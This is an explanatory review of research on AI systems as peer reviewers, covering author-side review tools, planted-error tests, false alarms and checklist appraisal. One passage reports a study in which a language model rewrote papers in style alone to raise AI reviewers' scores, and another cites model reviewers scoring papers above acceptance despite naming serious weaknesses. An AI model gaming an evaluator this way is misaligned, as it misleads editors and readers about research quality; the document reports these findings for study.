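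Anyone can read a public preprint, so Yang and colleagues revealed nothing secret when they sent heart-disease preprints to GPT-4o. But many preprints are also under review at a journal, whose reviewers must still follow its rules. Someone writing a systematic review could therefore give GPT-4o a medRxiv preprint while the journal forbids its reviewers to do the same. Unposted revisions, private data and the reviewers' reports remain confidential even after the preprint is public.

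### Tools for preprint authors

Authors can get an AI review before submitting without a journal's permission. Lemberger and colleagues found that researchers overwhelmingly preferred using AI this way to having it replace human reviewers. Authors can ignore the feedback, so a bad comment wastes only the time it takes to read and reject it.

Authors can choose between several such services, including AIPR, CMU Paper Reviewer, Stanford Agentic Reviewer and OpenAIReview, which differ greatly in how much they write. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Paper Reviewer* compares three of them on 78 papers, using a benchmark built from scientists' judgements of individual comments. Precision is the share of a tool's comments rated good under this benchmark.

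| Tool | Comments per paper | Precision | Good comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The last two columns come from multiplying the number of comments by the precision. CMU's tool has by far the best precision on its developers' own benchmark, but the longer reviews contain more good comments in total. An author with a week to spare before submission might prefer the longest review, while someone who had to answer every comment would probably want the shortest.

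An author can also use the feedback to improve the score without improving the research. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the source files of papers and AI reviews of them, and told it to rewrite the papers. The changes in style raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. If a tool gives a revised preprint a higher score, the author should check whether the methods or analysis have changed.

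Preprints.ai, another service, grades preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv. Hahnel's *Preprints.ai* describes nine AI agents that use Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini to review and then discuss each paper for about $1.50 to $2.00. The service gives a letter from A to E for research integrity and a number from 5 to 1 for novelty. It also checks automatically for problems such as duplicated images and inconsistent statistics.

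Hahnel runs the agents on different companies' models to make their judgements more independent, but shared errors limit that independence. The service also adjusts its grades using later publication records, including the rank of the journal. That may reduce leniency, but it repeats a problem from the heart-disease study, which treated success at a leading journal as a measure of quality. Hahnel calls validation the open question. Testing the grades requires hundreds of expert judgements across many fields, and Hahnel doubts that experts will supply them without an incentive.

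## Checking methods and finding planted errors

Testing a model reviewer with planted errors avoids much of the trouble with measuring it against expert judgements. Researchers alter a copy of a real paper by changing a number, reversing a conclusion or deleting a step in the method, then give the copy to the model. Because they know what they changed, they can count how often the model's reviews mention it.

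Leakage is also less of a worry because the altered copy has never been online, so a model can't have learned about the planted errors in training, although it might have memorized the original and detect the difference. The main drawback is that the results cover only the kinds of error that researchers thought to plant. A model could catch every wrong sum and still be unable to judge whether a study was worth doing.

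Human reviewers do badly on these tests. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which investigators put nine significant errors into manuscripts of randomised trials. Reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter of them found one or none. Kim and colleagues cite a worse result from a large machine-learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

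### Errors caught and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of flawed papers that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound papers that it does not flag. A model reviewer that reports a serious flaw in every paper has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is only 50%.

Specificity matters a lot when serious flaws are uncommon. Suppose 10 of 100 preprints have a serious flaw, and a model reviewer has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. It catches 6 of the 10 flawed preprints and raises false alarms about 9 of the 90 sound ones, so 6 of its 15 alarms are correct. If its specificity drops to 70%, it still catches 6 flawed preprints but raises 27 false alarms.

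Specificity is also harder to measure. Planting an error guarantees that a paper is flawed, but nothing guarantees that the original was sound.

### Two hundred articles from leading journals

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) treated papers published in top journals as sound. The sample was 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 general-science, life-science and clinical-medicine journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models, two proprietary and two open-weight, each reviewed every article under a blinded protocol.

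The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%), with rates ranging from 17.5% to 100% across models. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each manuscript. Each model detected 17.0% to 60.5% of these flaws. Hamroun concludes that both specificity and sensitivity are low.

The conclusion about sensitivity is sound, though the human reviewers who found three of nine errors were no better than the middle of that range. The conclusion about specificity depends on whether it is a mistake to judge a published paper harshly. *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review* (2026) cites extensive evidence that statistical problems are common in the published literature, from simple miscalculations to misused methods. A model that asks for major changes to an article in *Cell* may have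 found something that the journal's reviewers missed. The 75.6% also combines two very different recommendations, one of which, major revision, is a common step towards acceptance.

But the models disagree so much about the same articles that they can't all be right. The harshest model gave every article a bad verdict, so its verdicts are useless for sorting papers. If 59% of the articles really needed major changes, that model would be wrong about 41% of all the articles, and the mildest would be wrong about at least as many. If the true share were higher or lower, one of the two models would be wrong more often.

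Some of the disagreement may reflect how strict the reviewers are rather than which papers they think are better. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, 4.6 and 5.5, on 57 papers. Their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points, yet their rankings of the papers correlated at 0.73. Changing the threshold for acceptance could remove much of that gap.

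The only way to tell whether a model's harshness is justified is to check its criticisms. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports a test of whether three open models would find "clear errors" in articles from eight journals published by MDPI. All three flagged most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them. A check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases, both too complex to be sure about. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the flags were wrong.

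### Which errors the models miss

The best test of both kinds of mistake is *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, in which Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. All the preprints appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency, and ranged from subtle (a flipped sign on a minor term) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100).

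The researchers also had every system review the unaltered preprints, and they checked the complaints rather than assuming all of them were false. A program recalculated disputed numbers, computer algebra checked the mathematics, and panels of models judged the other complaints against the paper or the works it cited. The false-positive rate was below 10% for most systems. Checking complaints this way measures false alarms much better than counting harsh verdicts, although it relies heavily on models to judge other models.

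Three models each reviewed the papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors they found in the astrophysics preprints.

| Model | One sentence | 978 lines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The long prompt helped the weaker reviewers a lot and the strongest hardly at all. Tools helped where a model had to calculate something. With the long prompt, Claude's detection of numerical errors rose from 79% to 91% when it could run code, make repeated calls and look up papers. In astrophysics, citation errors were the hardest to find. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, found 47% of them because it always retrieves the cited papers, and no other system found more than 27%.

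OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found fewer than 3% of the errors, even in its training field, machine learning. Evidently, training a model to write like a reviewer doesn't necessarily teach it to check a paper.

Psychology papers gave a similar range of results. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten of them. The first batch was obvious and the models found everything, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how one paper's main outcome was calculated. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 errors and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30.

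All the systems together caught 93. Combining models appears to help much more here than in the tests of score averaging, but the tasks differ, since only one model has to notice an error, while an average also includes the models that got it wrong. Pooling reviews also pools their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on the ten papers in its best run, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were right. Rerunning the same model three times found no additional errors.

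The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which are harder to notice than wrong statements. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about pre-registration and about having reported every measure, and none of the systems' reviews mentioned either.

Older and smaller models find far fewer errors. Alharbi reports that the two open models in the test of affiliation bias detected 12.1% of a set of verified errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%. Giving them the papers' figures lowered detection and raised the scores they gave. In an early study by Liu and Shah, GPT-4 found the inserted errors in 7 of 13 short papers.

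*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* cites work by Mao and colleagues showing that a model reviewer can describe serious weaknesses in a paper and still score it above the acceptance threshold. The same could be true of the correctness score in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, which helped predict whether finance papers were published. Planting errors in some of those papers and scoring them again would show whether errors lower the score at all.

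### Reading the paper before reviewing it

A model that writes its review straight away may miss a contradiction between two distant parts of a paper. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada et al., 2026) tested whether making the model read the paper carefully first helps. Most of the team works at Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist.

In one study, researchers planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from five AI conferences, each in a separate copy of a paper. To measure how serious each contradiction was, they had a model map the paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, with links between points that support each other. A contradiction's distance is the number of links between the point it affects and a main claim. Contradicting a main claim itself gives a distance of 0, and contradictions at greater distances should matter less.

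Their reviewer, built on Claude Sonnet 4, goes through the main text three times, first to write an outline, then to take detailed notes on the evidence and possible weaknesses using that outline, and finally to write the review. When it wrote four reviews per paper, at least one caught the contradiction in more than 70% of distance-0 cases, about four times the rate of the next-best system. With a single review, it still beat the other systems by more than 20 percentage points on average.

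The other systems used OpenAI models, so part of the difference came from Claude. To separate the effect of the model from that of the reading stage, Teo and colleagues put the same Claude model into the review system that Liang and colleagues had built for GPT-4. Detection improved considerably, and the three-pass reviewer did considerably better still. Teo and colleagues attribute the first gain to the model alone, but some of it may come from seeing the whole text, because the original system cut off the end of each paper and their version of it did not. The second gain is the better estimate of what the reading stage adds.

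These detection rates include no penalty for false alarms, and careful notes on possible weaknesses could increase both detections and false alarms. The planted contradictions may also be easier to spot than real mistakes, since people who read 50 of them rated 34% as not following smoothly from the surrounding text.

Teo and colleagues therefore also tested the systems on papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because of an error. The table shows how often each system's review identified the error described in the withdrawal note, or at least a similar problem.

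| System | Same error | Similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| Three-pass reviewer | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| AgentReview | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| Liang and colleagues' system | 2.4% | 5.2% |

The three-pass reviewer was still the best, but it missed most of the errors. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, and all the systems were designed for machine-learning papers, so the drop isn't only due to real errors being harder to find. Some withdrawal notes are also vague. One mentions only "a flaw in Lemma 9". The three-pass review questioned whether that lemma was correct, but the judge model didn't count this as the same error.

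### GPT-4o on appraisal checklists

Standard appraisal in systematic reviews uses a list of specific questions, such as whether a trial assigned patients at random, so reviewers usually don't need an open-ended search for mistakes. Researchers have tested GPT-4o itself on answering such questions.

In a test published in April 2026, GPT-4o appraised the methods of randomised trials in a sample of 800 articles from two databases, McMaster PLUS and Clinical Hedges. The researchers compared its judgements with human ones using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If half of the articles pass and the model is equally accurate on both halves, a coefficient of 0.43 means it is right about 71% of the time, and 0.10 about 55%.

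| Method | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT, a smaller model trained for the task | 0.466 |
| GPT-4o, full text | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o checking BioLinkBERT's answers, full text | 0.391 |
| o3-mini, best result | 0.272 |
| GPT-4o or o3-mini, title and abstract | 0.100 at most |

GPT-4o did about as well as the specialised model when it had the full text, and it gave a reason for its judgement on each criterion. Having it check BioLinkBERT's answers did not improve the results. With only the abstract, GPT-4o did barely better than guessing.

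Abstracts were enough for GPT-4o to score the overall quality of journal articles. The result for trials was different, probably because abstracts often leave out details such as how the trial handled patients who dropped out. The trial result shows that GPT-4o can use the details in a full paper when the prompt includes specific questions about them. The heart-disease prompt included the full text but no such questions.

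In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, Dun, Couperus and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 110 published studies of the costs and benefits of medical care. They turned 26 items from CHEERS, a checklist of what such studies should report, into yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o had to answer each question, explain its answer and quote the supporting passage.

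Two trained people then rated each answer for accuracy and support. They gave different ratings to a quarter of the 2,860 answers, so Dun and colleagues analysed the results twice, once with the lower rating and once with the higher. GPT-4o's yes or no was right 78% of the time by the lower ratings and 95% by the higher ones. (The paper gives 72.3% as the lower figure, which leaves out 152 accurate answers with weak support.)

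GPT-4o identified 86% to 99% of the items that studies failed to report, depending on the ratings. These omissions are the faults a reviewer would want to catch. It also wrongly marked 8% to 25% of the reported items as missing, so its total scores were stricter than the human ones. It may have made these errors partly because Dun and colleagues did not instruct it to look at supplementary files.

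That is a far better record on omissions than the systems had with the psychology papers, probably because a checklist specifies what to look for. However, the raters had already seen GPT-4o's explanation and quotation when they judged its answers, which may have persuaded them. The test would have been stricter if they had filled in the checklist themselves before seeing GPT-4o's answers.

Performance also varied a lot between items, so an average over 26 items can hide one on which the model is no use. GPT-4o was excellent at recognising whether a study described its uncertainty. But it almost always answered yes when asked whether a study described its background and objectives, including in the few cases where the raters disagreed.

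Other models do well on reporting checklists too. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (2025) tested several on CONSORT, the equivalent checklist for randomised trials. The best averaged an F1 score of 0.89, at least 40 percentage points above the previous best system. Another model scored 0.86 and gave identical results in three runs, and the researchers used it to check 21,041 articles.

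But CHEERS and CONSORT cover what a paper reports, and a paper can fully describe a bad method. Judging whether the method was sound is harder, which may be why GPT-4o's appraisals of trial methods agreed only moderately with people's.

### Criticisms based on a mistake

False alarms in reviews are not new. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that 15.2% of the criticisms in the conference reviews they studied were wrong or had a false premise, and that 26.4% of the questions were already answered in the paper. They call such criticisms and questions misinformed.

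These were reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. The conference collected the reviews before ChatGPT's release, so people almost certainly wrote them. The figures are therefore a human benchmark for false alarms, and it would be unfair to expect a model reviewer to raise none. The benchmark is rough because 15 graduate students judged 657 points from a single conference.

A criticism can combine true and false premises. For example, a reviewer might write that a method is impractical because it needs twice the memory and the paper never tests it on large datasets. The memory claim may be true while the paper's appendix contains the test. Ryu and colleagues therefore had a model split each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and used a logic program to confirm that the premises led to the conclusion. The annotators then judged each premise separately.

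Eight language models agreed only moderately with the annotators on which points were misinformed (a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4). They did better when judging one premise at a time than when judging a whole criticism.

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar difficulty on a larger scale in *HalluPeer*. They inserted unsupported claims into human-written reviews, using a collection of 12,000 papers and 38,000 reviews, and tested whether existing detectors could find them. The detectors struggled to tell the inserted claims from legitimate criticism. To know whether a criticism is right, an editor still has to check it against the paper.
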